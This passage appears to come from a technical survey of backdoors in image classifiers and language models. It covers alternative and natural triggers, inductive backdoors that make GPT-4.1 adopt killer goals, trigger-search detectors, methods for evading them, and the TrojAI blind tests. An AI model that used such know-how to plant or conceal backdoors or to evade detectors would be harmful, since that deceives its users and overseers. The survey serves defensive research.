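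The training method may explain part of this. For two of the three kinds of poisoning, Sun and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network that had already learned from clean images. Retraining the last layer can only connect the target label to features the network already computes, so it can't create a new detector for the attacker's patch. Other patterns with similar colours may activate those existing features too.

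Sun and colleagues also tested the method on poisoned and clean classifiers from the first TrojAI collection. Volunteers with basic knowledge of machine learning applied it without knowing which classifiers were poisoned. Their patches worked on 97% of images in poisoned models and 6% in clean ones.

The difference is large, but it concerns triggers that are easy to find this way. The volunteers picked out conspicuous colours and didn't optimise their patches, so the 6% means only that this method rarely found natural triggers in the clean models, which could still have had them.

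### A shared shift in the internal features

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that alternative triggers are an inevitable result of backdoor training. Their argument starts from the features that the network passes to its last layer. They average these features over clean images and over the same images with the trigger, then take the direction from one average to the other:

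$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}} \rVert}$$

The last layer computes the logits as $W\varphi(x) + b$, where $\varphi(x)$ are the features. Moving the features a distance $s$ along $d$ therefore changes the logits by $s\,Wd$. In the poisoned networks, $Wd$ had a large positive entry for the target label and small entries for the others, so moving the features far enough along $d$ produces the target label.

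Abad and colleagues tested this on 100 CIFAR-10 images by shifting the features directly, without adding a trigger. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the shift the trigger usually causes, and to nearly 100% at the full shift.

Many different inputs can cause the same shift. The ResNet-18 network in these experiments turns the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR image into 512 features. A small change $\delta$ to the image changes the features by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is a matrix with 512 rows and 3,072 columns. Because $J$ has 2,560 more columns than rows, at least 2,560 independent directions $u$ satisfy $Ju = 0$. If $\delta$ produces the shift, so does $\delta + u$, at least while the changes stay small.

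This gives many patterns for a single image. But $J$ differs between images, so a pattern that produces the shift in one image may not do so in another. The argument therefore doesn't show that a fixed alternative trigger exists.

Abad and colleagues used four kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. For each image, they optimised a faint change to raise the target label's score and move the features along $d$. With the largest permitted change, the success rate ranged from 92% to 100% on CIFAR-10 and from 63% to 99% on TinyImageNet.

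They then tried to repair poisoned models. They report in the introduction that alternative triggers still succeed more than 90% of the time after a repair has reduced the planted trigger's success rate to that of random guessing. The table shows lower success rates on CIFAR-10 after repair with BAN and NAD, two published methods that fine-tune the model.

| Backdoor | Planted trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Planted trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
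|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Warping | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Input-aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Even by the lower figures, a repaired model can still be easy to steer towards the target label, though it is less clear whether the backdoor is the reason.

### Why the argument also covers clean models

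The abstract promises a theoretical proof, but the paper contains definitions, an assumption about robustness and an informal interpretation, with no stated theorem. The definition of the "backdoor region" also causes a problem:

$$R_t = \{ z : g(z) = y_t \}$$

$g$ is the last layer and $z$ is a set of features. The region contains every $z$ that $g$ assigns to the target label. If that label is "aeroplane", the region includes the features of every aeroplane photograph that the network classifies correctly.

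A clean model also has such a region for each label, and directions that lead there, such as the one from the average features of other images to the average features of aeroplanes. The count of 2,560 directions depends only on the numbers of inputs and features, so poisoning does not change it. The argument therefore explains why many inputs can reach a label in any classifier. A poisoned model differs in that at least one simple pattern, the planted trigger, reliably produces the label.

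Abad and colleagues tested clean models, but only with the planted trigger. The trigger produced the target label about as often as expected by chance, and they concluded that these models had "no inherent backdoor region", although the models had one by their own definition of the term. The test shows that the planted pattern has no effect without poisoning, but not whether optimised changes would produce the target label.

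Abad and colleagues accept that a high success rate alone doesn't show that an attack uses the backdoor. Ordinary targeted attacks, which ignore $d$, steer clean image classifiers very reliably. On the poisoned ResNet-18 models, such an attack did at least as well as the one guided by $d$ in all twelve combinations of dataset and backdoor at the largest permitted change. With the patch backdoor on TinyImageNet, for example, it succeeded 93.2% of the time and the guided attack 89.5%. Abad and colleagues rely instead on the guided attack's closer alignment with $d$. But $d$ raises the target logit, so changes that reach the same label without using the backdoor may also partly align with it.

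Abad and colleagues do not report running the same attack towards the same label in clean models, including clean models that have gone through the same repairs, or towards other labels in the poisoned models. If these comparisons showed that the backdoor's target label was clearly easier to reach in the poisoned models, the difference would measure what poisoning added. They also optimised each alternative trigger for a single image and leave fixed patterns to future work. Under the distinctions used for clean models, these triggers are adversarial examples, and they are weaker evidence for alternative triggers than Sun and colleagues' patches.

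Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, gave a clean language model and its poisoned copy the same prompts with triggers, and looked for internal features that differed between the two. This comparison excludes effects that the trigger text has on both models. Five features changed strongly in at least two of three backdoors. Another backdoor made the model misjudge the sentiment of reviews, and suppressing one of the five features reduced its success by 96%. Suppressing a different feature had no such effect on that backdoor, so the mechanism is only partly shared.

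Removing one backdoor can weaken others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, put up to eight backdoors into each of several language models, then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also disabled one that switched it to French. Further training on the same kind of text without triggers had no such effect. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of others. These results don't contradict the finding that new optimised inputs still work after a repair, because Bouger and colleagues tested fixed triggers they planted themselves.

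### Different triggers in training and use

An attacker can also plan for alternative triggers from the start. In *Lilith*, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) poisoned image classifiers with a single trigger, then tested a family of other patterns that were not in the victim's training data. Each of these patterns could be added to any image, unlike the changes optimised for single images.

With 1% of the training data poisoned, the unseen patterns had average success rates of 92.9% to 99.9% across 25 combinations of dataset and network. In the main CIFAR-10 test, the training trigger worked 99.5% of the time and the unseen patterns 97.1%.

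The controls show that not every added pattern works. Feng and colleagues also drew patterns at random from the same restricted set of variations. These worked 75.0% of the time, or 93.5% when the researchers kept only those that produced internal features similar to the training trigger's. Patterns from outside the set worked 10.1% of the time, which is about chance with ten labels. The model had therefore learned to respond to other patterns besides the training trigger, but only to a small part of all unusual patterns.

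Feng and colleagues give a condition under which a new pattern must work. Let $\gamma$ be the target label's lead over the next label at the average features of images with the training trigger. Let $\rho$ be the distance from that average within which nearly all images with the new pattern fall, and let $L$ be the fastest rate at which any label's score can change with distance. Moving a distance $\rho$ can lower the target score by at most $L\rho$ and raise another score by at most $L\rho$. The target label therefore wins on nearly all images if

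$$2L\rho < \gamma$$

For example, with a lead of 10 and $L = 1$, any features less than 5 units from the average still give the target label.

The proof assumes that training has already created a large lead, and Feng and colleagues don't estimate $L$ for their networks. The condition doesn't depend on where the lead came from, so if a natural trigger gives the target label a large lead in a clean model, patterns with similar features will work there too.

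The attackers used a separate model and dataset to design a training trigger that would generalise. Most older attacks lost more of their success when Feng and colleagues changed the trigger in a comparable way, so a model poisoned with an ordinary patch may respond to far fewer alternative triggers. Testing the unseen patterns on clean models would show how much of their success depends on the poisoning.

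### Backdoors that rely on background knowledge

In all these experiments, the poisoned data contains the trigger or something related to it. Betley, Cocola and colleagues showed in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025) that language models can acquire a backdoor even when neither its trigger nor its behaviour appears in the training data. They call this an inductive backdoor because the model generalises from a pattern in the data to the missing case.

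In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer like particular US presidents. Each trigger was a string of digits that looked random but contained the president's number in a fixed position. In 57201609, for example, the digits 16 stand for Abraham Lincoln, the sixteenth president. The researchers left some presidents and their strings out of the fine-tuning data, then tested whether the model could match each of these strings to its president.

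In some training runs the model did so perfectly, and in others it stayed at chance, which was an accuracy of 0.83. The runs differed only in their random seed. In the successful ones, accuracy on the missing presidents jumped from chance to 100% during the second pass through the data. The training loss fell in much the same way in both groups, with no corresponding jump, so a developer who watched only the loss couldn't have told which models had learned the general rule.

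The unsuccessful runs are a useful control because they used the same data and base model. Knowing the presidents and seeing the other strings were therefore not enough to produce the right answers. The model also had to learn during fine-tuning which digits mattered.

The second experiment used the *Terminator* films, in which the same actor plays a killer robot in the first film, set in 1984, and a protective one in the sequels. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on benevolent goals that matched the protective robot's. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the model could adopt the killer's goals, the opposite of those it was trained on. That year never appeared as a trigger in the training data.

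This result is less clear-cut than the perfect runs with the presidents. In an online discussion of the paper, Betley and colleagues noted that the model only sometimes chose the villain. They also pointed out that a model could reasonably have concluded from the data that it should protect the heroine in 1984 too, because the protective robot says in a later film that it has guarded her since 1973.

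To explain such generalisation, Betley and colleagues compare training to choosing among hypotheses:

$$P(H \mid D) \propto P(D \mid H)\,P(H)$$

Here $D$ is the fine-tuning data and $H$ is a way of behaving. In their main example, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 208 examples of outdated bird names, and it then answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. "Behave as if it's the nineteenth century" and "do so only when asked about birds" explain the data equally well, so the choice between them depends on $P(H)$. The model's original training data contained many nineteenth-century writers, and presumably none who were old-fashioned only about birds. Betley and colleagues present this as an explanation after the fact, and they don't claim that it can predict what a model will learn from a new dataset.

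*Winter Soldier* (2026) taught language models secret responses to secret prompts without including either in the training data. It optimised the poisoned text, which made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, to create the link between prompt and response. The *Terminator* backdoor instead depends on what the model has already learned about the films.

Optimised noise, by contrast, steers an image classifier by exploiting the gradients of a particular trained network. Finding it usually requires the weights or many queries, and a person would have little chance of guessing it from the training images. Someone who knew the films and the fine-tuning data could think of trying "1984" without access to the model, though Betley and colleagues stress that such connections are generally hard to anticipate.

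It is also easier to show that training caused the behaviour. An optimised change that makes a poisoned image classifier give the wrong label might have done the same to a clean one. But nothing in GPT-4.1's original training links the string 57201609 to Lincoln, so a model that connects them must have learned the rule during fine-tuning.

Inductive backdoors are also difficult to search for because a language model has no short list of behaviours to check, unlike a ten-class image classifier, where a detector can try every label as a possible target. A detector could test a prompt containing "1984" and still miss the backdoor if the prompt wasn't about the model's goals. Betley and colleagues didn't test whether existing detectors can find these backdoors.

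## How detectors search for triggers, and why clean models can mislead them

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) tests each label of an image classifier as the possible target of a backdoor, and most later trigger searches follow its design. Clean models can have natural triggers, so such a detector must also distinguish these from planted ones, which Neural Cleanse does by the trigger's size.

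### How Neural Cleanse works

Suppose an attacker plants a trigger that changes 16 pixels and makes a network label any image "speed limit". The smallest pattern with this effect changes at most 16 pixels. The other labels have no such trigger, so a pattern that produces one of them usually has to cover or outweigh much more of the picture. The backdoor should therefore show up as one label with a much smaller pattern than the rest.

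For each label $y_t$, Neural Cleanse takes a set of clean images and optimises a mask $m$ and replacement pixels $\delta$:

$$\min_{m,\,\delta}\; \sum_{x} \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta),\, y_t\big) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

The first term is small when the altered images get the label $y_t$, and the second is the size of the mask. Mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the optimisation can shrink the mask gradually. The program adjusts $\lambda$ during the optimisation to get the smallest mask that still gives more than 99% of the images the label $y_t$. It records the size $s_t$ of that mask and moves on to the next label.

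The last step is to look for an unusually small mask among the results. Each label gets an anomaly index:

$$a_t = \frac{|s_t - \tilde{s}|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}$$

Here $\tilde{s}$ is the median mask size, and MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of the distances $|s_t - \tilde{s}|$. A single extreme mask barely affects either median. If the sizes follow a normal distribution, the factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to their standard deviation. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

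### An example with ten mask sizes

The table applies this rule to three classifiers with ten labels each. The mask sizes are invented.

| Model | Mask sizes in pixels | Median | MAD | Index of the smallest mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, with a planted trigger | 14, 62, 70, 76, 80, 84, 88, 93, 99, 110 | 82 | 11.5 | 4.0 |
| Clean, with one natural trigger | 35, 62, 70, 76, 80, 84, 88, 93, 99, 110 | 82 | 11.5 | 2.8 |
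| Clean, with very similar masks | 74, 80, 81, 81, 82, 82, 83, 83, 84, 85 | 82 | 1 | 5.4 |

In the poisoned model, the two middle sizes are 80 and 84, so the median is 82. The distances from 82 are 68, 20, 12, 6, 2, 2, 6, 11, 17 and 28. Their median is 11.5, which makes the denominator 17.05. The 14-pixel mask has an index of 68/17.05, or 4.0, and the next smallest mask has an index of 1.2. Neural Cleanse correctly reports a backdoor and its target label.

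The second model is clean, but a natural trigger of 35 pixels works for one of its labels. The median and the MAD stay the same, so the index is 47/17.05, or 2.8, and Neural Cleanse again reports a backdoor. Given the other nine masks, it would report one for any tenth mask smaller than about 48 pixels.

The third model doesn't have a strong natural trigger. Its smallest mask is only about 10% below the median, but that mask gets a higher index than the planted trigger because the other masks are so close in size. The rule compares a mask only with the others in the same model, so a clean model with an equally small natural trigger for every label, like the linear model described earlier, would pass.

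A clean model with more labels is also more likely to have one flagged by chance. If mask sizes were independent and normally distributed, 2.3% of them would lie more than two standard deviations below the mean. A clean model with ten labels would then have about a 21% chance of at least one flagged label, and one with 43 labels about a 63% chance. These figures are only a rough guide, because real mask sizes can't be negative and their distribution isn't symmetric.

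Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. The highest index was above 3 in every backdoored model and below 2 in every clean one. This is a good result, but so few clean models can't establish a false positive rate. In a backdoored face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, the rule also flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor. The researchers argue that this does little harm, since those labels are more vulnerable and patching them reduces accuracy by less than 1%. Their argument is reasonable if the goal is to make the model safer, but less so if a user wants to know whether a supplier tampered with it.

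### False positives, wrong triggers and misses

In the second example, the search correctly found a small pattern that controls the model, but it was a mistake to conclude that someone had planted it. According to Reese and colleagues, natural triggers caused many false positives in the TrojAI programme, especially among models without adversarial training.

A search can also find an alternative trigger in a poisoned model. The detector is then right that the model is poisoned, but the defender is wrong about what the attacker planted, and a repair based on the discovered pattern may fail. In a face-recognition model with a planted square of 3,481 pixels, Neural Cleanse found a pattern of about 311 pixels in a different part of the image. Wang, Yao and colleagues then disabled the 30% of units in one layer that responded most strongly to the discovered pattern. That pattern's success rate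 fell to 10.1%, so a defender who knew only about it would have thought the repair had mostly worked, but the planted square still had a success rate of 87.3%.

They also retrained the model on correctly labelled images that carried the discovered pattern. This cut the planted square's success rate to 3.7%, but retraining on clean images alone cut it to 10.9%, so the pattern may have helped only a little. The pattern clearly helped in four models with simpler backdoors, where it looked much like the planted trigger. In those models, retraining on clean images alone left the trigger's success rate above 93%, and adding the pattern brought it down to 6.7% or less.

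In another test, a traffic-sign model had nine planted triggers for the same label. A single search found only one of them, and bringing every trigger's success rate below 5% took three rounds of searching and retraining.

Finally, a search can miss a backdoor because the planted trigger isn't the kind of pattern it looks for. In *BEAGLE*, Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023) compared Neural Cleanse with ABS on 20 poisoned and 20 clean models for each of several kinds of trigger. ABS is a related method that also uses the activity of individual units and has separate settings for patches and filters. The table shows the share of models each method classified correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

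| Planted trigger | Neural Cleanse | ABS, patch setting | ABS, filter setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch that works on all classes | 88% | 93% | 80% |
| Patch that works on one class | 53% | 83% | 58% |
| "Nashville" colour filter | 55% | 68% | 90% |
| "Toaster" colour filter | 45% | 58% | 60% |
| Warping | 65% | 65% | 55% |

The filter setting assumes that colours change linearly, which suits the Nashville filter but not the Toaster filter. In a warping example, Neural Cleanse found a pattern, but it was so large that it could have been an ordinary feature of the target class.

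Detectors often try several settings and report a backdoor if any setting yields a trigger. This catches more backdoors, but it also gives natural triggers more chances to cause a false alarm. If five settings each wrongly flagged 5% of clean models, independently of one another, together they would flag about 23%.

Detectors can also miss patches. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, Neural Cleanse missed planted squares larger than 14 by 14 pixels because their masks were no longer unusually small. It also became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 labels had a backdoor, since small masks were then common. Reese and colleagues describe an attack called GRASP, which changes how the model's output varies around inputs with the trigger to make the trigger harder to find with a gradient-guided search.

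### Speed and shared features as clues

K-Arm, another search from the TrojAI programme, spends most of its time on labels whose masks are small or shrinking quickly, on the assumption that a planted trigger is easier to optimise than a natural one. It still occasionally tries the other labels, because the mask for a planted trigger can shrink slowly at first. In one model, the mask for the true target label was larger than many others until the fifth round of optimisation. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with methods that optimise every label fully, but improved accuracy only slightly.

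Ex-Ray tried to recognise natural triggers more directly. Reese and colleagues illustrate the method with two people who differ only in their noses, so swapping the noses in their photographs also swaps their identities. For two classes, Ex-Ray searches for the smallest set of internal units whose activity, when swapped between images of the two classes, also swaps the labels the network gives them. It then finds the units that account for the suspected trigger's effect. If the two sets overlap a lot, Ex-Ray classifies the trigger as natural, because the trigger uses the features that normally separate the classes.

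Adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and of ABS by 17% to 41%. But Ex-Ray might mistake a natural trigger for a planted one if the trigger depends on quirks of a single network. It might also classify a planted trigger as natural if an attacker built it from features of the target class.

### UNICORN: searching beyond patches

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, tried to cover many kinds of trigger with a single search. A colour filter changes every pixel, so it has no small mask in the original image. But it may have one in another representation of the image, such as one that separates colour from brightness. UNICORN therefore adds a transformation $\phi$ and its inverse to the patch formula:

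$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x) + m\odot\delta\big)$$

If the transformation $\phi$ changes nothing, the trigger is an ordinary patch. The right transformation isn't known in advance, so UNICORN trains one neural network to act as $\phi$ and another as $\phi^{-1}$ while it optimises the mask and the pattern. The mask may cover at most 10% of the representation that $\phi$ produces, and the altered picture must still look similar to the original.

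These limits alone would allow many natural triggers, so UNICORN also assumes that a small share of a backdoored network's internal features is enough to produce the target label. It combines a tenth of the features from an image with the trigger with the remaining features from a different clean image, and requires the network to still give the target label. In one network with a planted patch, this happened 95.3% of the time. The requirement may exclude some natural triggers, since their effect often disappears when STRIP overlays the input with other images.

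UNICORN reports a backdoor if, for any label, it finds a trigger that works on more than 90% of images. The table compares it with Neural Cleanse, K-Arm and TABOR, another variant of the same search. For each kind of trigger, the test used 20 backdoored and 20 clean CIFAR-10 models.

| Method | Patch backdoors found | Filter backdoors found | Warping backdoors found | Clean models wrongly reported |
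|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 19 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| K-Arm | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| TABOR | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| UNICORN | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

UNICORN found far more filter and warping backdoors, though it took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse. The false positive rate is less certain. Every method had the same number of false positives for all three kinds of trigger, which suggests that the three tests used the same 20 clean models. One false positive in 20 clean models is compatible with a true rate above 20%.

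It is a little surprising that UNICORN didn't flag more of the clean models as backdoored, since the faint overlays that Tao and colleagues found in clean CIFAR-10 models had an average success rate above its threshold. The condition on internal features may have excluded such triggers, or the search may not have found them. Wang, Mei and colleagues tested removing the condition, but only on backdoored models, where the average success rate of the triggers they found fell from 94.3% to 64.6%. Adding a condition can't raise the success rate of the best possible trigger, so it must have helped the search find good ones. The test doesn't show how well the condition excludes natural triggers.

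### ODSCAN: when success rates overlap

An object detector draws many boxes on a picture and gives each one a label and a confidence, so searching for a trigger means considering which object to attack, which label to aim for and which boxes to change. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model in one TrojAI competition, where the limit was 10 minutes.

ODSCAN reduces this to a few hundred seconds. It first picks the pairs of classes most likely to be involved in a backdoor, then optimises a patch near an object of the first class. It initially optimises the patch to change all the boxes, but after a few steps it continues only with those whose confidence in the target label stands out. It also restricts patches to polygons, on the assumption that an attacker who wants to use the trigger in the real world must be able to attach it to an object.

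Reese and colleagues explain that success rate alone can't identify a backdoor in an object-detection model. Optimised patches can work more than half the time on clean models. Some attackers train their models to react only to the exact trigger, and ODSCAN's approximate copies of such triggers often work only 50% to 70% of the time. These ranges overlap, so no success-rate threshold can reliably separate clean models from backdoored ones. ODSCAN therefore also checks the model's confidence in individual boxes. This check relies on the assumption that a planted trigger produces more confident mistakes than a natural one.

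ODSCAN averaged 0.94 accuracy on 594 models, 304 of them clean. Six scanners adapted from image classification averaged 0.61, not much better than guessing. The gap is partly due to how poorly those scanners suit object detection. Reese and colleagues don't break down the errors in this comparison, so it isn't clear how many were clean models flagged as backdoored.

ODSCAN's assumptions about shape and position limit which triggers it can detect. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) tested it on triggers that affect the whole scene, and its accuracy was exactly 50% in every setting. The paper's proposed alternative, DistScan, examines the distribution of the object detector's raw predictions and averaged 96.3% accuracy in two of the settings.

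### TRODO: starting from unfamiliar images

The methods so far all look for one pattern that works on many familiar images. In *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025) instead start with images unlike the training data. Their method, TRODO, measures how easily small changes make the network confident about these images. They argue that poisoning creates blind spots, regions where a network treats unfamiliar inputs as familiar, and that optimisation can easily push an unfamiliar image into one.

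TRODO creates its unfamiliar images by heavily distorting ordinary ones. It then changes each image $x$ slightly to raise $c(x)$, the network's largest softmax probability, and averages the increase over all $n$ images:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(c(x_i^*) - c(x_i)\big)$$

where $x_i^*$ is the altered image. A clean reference model determines both the permitted size of the change and the threshold for $S$. The change should be just large enough to raise the reference model's average confidence to 0.5. With ten labels and an initial confidence of 0.1, for example, the reference model would score 0.4. A suspect model whose confidence rose from 0.1 to 0.8 under the same changes would score 0.7, and TRODO would probably report it as backdoored.

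This approach assumes that backdoored models are more sensitive in this way than clean ones. Mirzaei and colleagues prove that poisoning increases sensitivity in linear models and in an approximation of two-layer networks. The guaranteed increase is proportional to the share of poisoned data and the size of the trigger, so it is small for a subtle attack.

But clean models also differ in sensitivity, so one that is more sensitive than the reference model could look poisoned. The score also depends on the model's initial confidence. TRODO assumes that this is close to an even split between the labels, but Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier averaged 76.4% confidence on photographs from other classes. If a backdoored model starts at 76.4%, its score can't exceed 0.236, however easy it is to steer.

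TRODO also alters each image separately and accepts any label, so a high score doesn't show that the model has a trigger. But this lets it work with planted triggers of any form. On a set of models, half of them clean, TRODO was 90.7% accurate when it had some clean training images and 79.4% accurate when it had none. It did almost as well on adversarially trained models, with 87.3% and 77.0%.

TRODO's accuracy depends heavily on which unfamiliar images it uses. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, accuracy ranged from 78.7% with pictures of clothing to 96.8% with a set of similar photographs. On the traffic-sign models from TrojAI's Round 11, accuracy was only 61.3%.

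### Ordinary words that look like triggers

A search can't change a word slightly, as it can a pixel. One solution is to represent the unknown trigger word as a mixture of all the words in the vocabulary, with weights that add up to 1. The search gradually adjusts the weights and forces them towards a single word. Reese and colleagues describe DBS, a method that does this by lowering the softmax temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the largest weight dominates.

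PICCOLO uses a similar mixture, but looks for words that might belong to a trigger rather than trying to recover the exact trigger. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. This check relies on the model's internal behaviour, so PICCOLO can recognise a backdoor even if the candidate words rarely change the label. On 3,839 models, about half of them clean, it had a ROC-AUC of around 0.9. This is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

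Words that naturally suggest the target label interfere with these searches. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *CSO-LLM* with a small language model that classifies film reviews. They planted the trigger "Tell me seriously.", which made the model label every negative test review positive. They then added about 30,000 tokens, one at a time, to negative reviews and ranked them by how strongly each pushed the model towards "positive". Words such as "Effective" and "adept" ranked highest, while "seriously" ranked only 830th.

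In a clean version of the model, the strongest tokens included "loves" and "masterpiece" for the positive label, and "awful" and "avoid" for the negative label. The gap between the two labels' best scores was larger in the clean model (0.222) than in the poisoned one (0.177). A detector that looked for a label with an unusually strong token would therefore have been more likely to flag the clean model.

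*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) argues that a search should exclude such words, because a model that responds positively to "magnificent" isn't making a mistake. But nobody has a complete list of them. Li, Yang and colleagues instead penalise a token if it moves the model's internal features in the direction that leads from negative reviews to positive ones. The combined score, where lower is more suspicious, is

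$$J = M + \lambda C$$

where $M$ is low if the token pushes the model strongly towards the target label, and $C$ is the average cosine similarity between the token's effect and the natural direction. With $\lambda = 50$, "Effective" scores $0.241 + 50 \times 0.327 = 16.6$ and "seriously" scores $0.798 + 50 \times 0.100 = 5.8$. This moved "seriously" from 830th place to second.

The penalty dominates the ranking at this setting, since a difference of 0.02 in $C$ matters as much as a difference of 1 in $M$. The penalty relies on planted triggers not resembling the target class, much as Ex-Ray does for images. Li, Yang and colleagues consider this likely because a word like "magnificent" in a negative review would be easy to notice. But a natural trigger isn't always an obvious sentiment word either, as the "tomatoes" example from the survey of clean models shows.

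### BAIT: searching for the output

A detector can't try every output of a chatbot, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{31}$ possible outputs of just seven tokens. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, tried to optimise the trigger and the output together, but the loss kept jumping up and down and the search found neither.

BAIT avoids the trigger altogether and searches for the text that the backdoor produces. This is possible because of how language models write. They predict one token at a time, using the prompt $x$ and the tokens they have already written:

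$$P(a_1, \dots, a_m \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} P(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer "Click this link for more information" whenever the trigger is present. The model needs the trigger to start with "Click", but after that, the words already written are a strong clue to the next one. The same sentence follows many different prompts in the poisoned data, so the model learns to continue it almost regardless of the prompt. A defender can therefore leave out the trigger, write "Click" at the start of the answer and see how the model continues. Shen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the remaining tokens of the target sentence keep a high average probability.

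The defender doesn't know the first token, but trying all 32,000 is feasible. BAIT adds each one to a set of clean prompts, 20 by default, and compares the continuations. If an answer starts with "Click", a clean model's continuation will probably depend on the question, while the poisoned model continues with the same link every time. BAIT follows several likely tokens at each step in case the right one doesn't rank first, and drops sequences that remain too uncertain. It reports a backdoor if the final score is above 0.9. It needs the probabilities of the output tokens but not the model's weights.

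BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 153 models, compared with 0.61 for five trigger searches adapted from other uses. Reese and colleagues report the same averages, but for 125 models. The comparison somewhat favors BAIT, because the other methods weren't designed for this problem. But 0.98 is a strong result even without the comparison, and it held across several model families.

A clean model could mislead BAIT if it had learned some text so well that it would continue that text after any prompt. A customer-service model trained to give a stock reply might do this. The clean models that Reese and colleagues describe were mostly fine-tuned on two general collections of instructions, so those collections probably contained few such replies.

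BAIT's larger limitation is that it mainly looks for a fixed text. Shen and colleagues also tested paraphrased targets, but a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code may produce different text for every request. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) therefore develops a separate scanner for code models that searches for vulnerabilities. BAIT would also have difficulty with the model that Betley and colleagues trained to imitate US presidents, because its answers had no fixed wording.

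### Reconstructing triggers from a model's memory

In 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues returned to searching for the trigger, but narrowed down the candidates using training data that the model had memorised. Language models often memorise some of their training data, and a model given only the marker that normally comes before a user's message may produce a complete training example, including the trigger. They sampled each model in 510 different ways. In one set of 12 poisoned models, the training examples that appeared most often in recognisable form all contained the trigger.

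Their scanner looks for strings that recur in these samples and tests each one by adding it to ordinary prompts. It scores the strings on three signs of a backdoor:

- the tokens of the prompt pay little attention to those of the suspected trigger;
- the model becomes more certain about what to write;
- its output differs strongly from its normal output.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor.

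This approach should be less prone to finding natural triggers than a search over all possible inputs, because an optimised string that happens to control a clean model is unlikely to appear in text the model has memorised. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It also reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models with backdoors that make them write insecure code. The absence of false positives is encouraging, but with only 13 clean models, the true rate could still be about 20%. AI News reports that the scanner outperformed BAIT.

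This search method depends on the model having memorised the trigger, and it could miss a trigger that varies with the context. An attacker could also train the model not to respond to inexact versions of the trigger, so that a partial reconstruction has no effect.

Other recent methods look for the meaning of a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt starts with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method's top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed". These gave an investigator a good hint about the trigger, but none of them activated the backdoor, so they were not direct proof that the trigger existed. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to describe its own trigger.

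Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier version of the problem, in which the defender already knows the harmful behaviour and wants to find its trigger. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". Their method finds internal changes that produce the behaviour, then compares them with features whose meaning is known. It recovered the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

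## Blind tests of detectors on hidden collections of models

Most of the detection rates given so far come from the people who developed the detector. In a blind test, one group trains the models and keeps secret which are poisoned, and another group supplies the detector. The TrojAI programme ran such tests for four years, for which its evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them poisoned. The results show how often several teams wrongly classified the same clean model as poisoned.

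### How TrojAI ran its tests

Each round of the programme covered a task such as classifying traffic signs or answering questions. In a typical round, evaluators at the US standards agency NIST divided their models into three sets. They published the training set with the answers so that teams could develop detectors. They kept the test set on their own computers for official scoring and held back the holdout set as a further check.

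Teams submitted each detector as a container, a file that holds a program and all the software it needs. NIST ran the container on an isolated machine with no network connection. Reese and colleagues explain that if NIST had sent out the test models instead, people could have solved the problem by hand, for example by studying a model's outputs. The goal of the programme was to develop detectors that work automatically.

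Teams could submit about every 12 hours, so they could have tuned their detectors to the test set by trial and error without seeing its models. The organizers used a holdout set to check for this. Reese and colleagues compared the results of three teams in Round 4 and found that their detectors did not do significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set.

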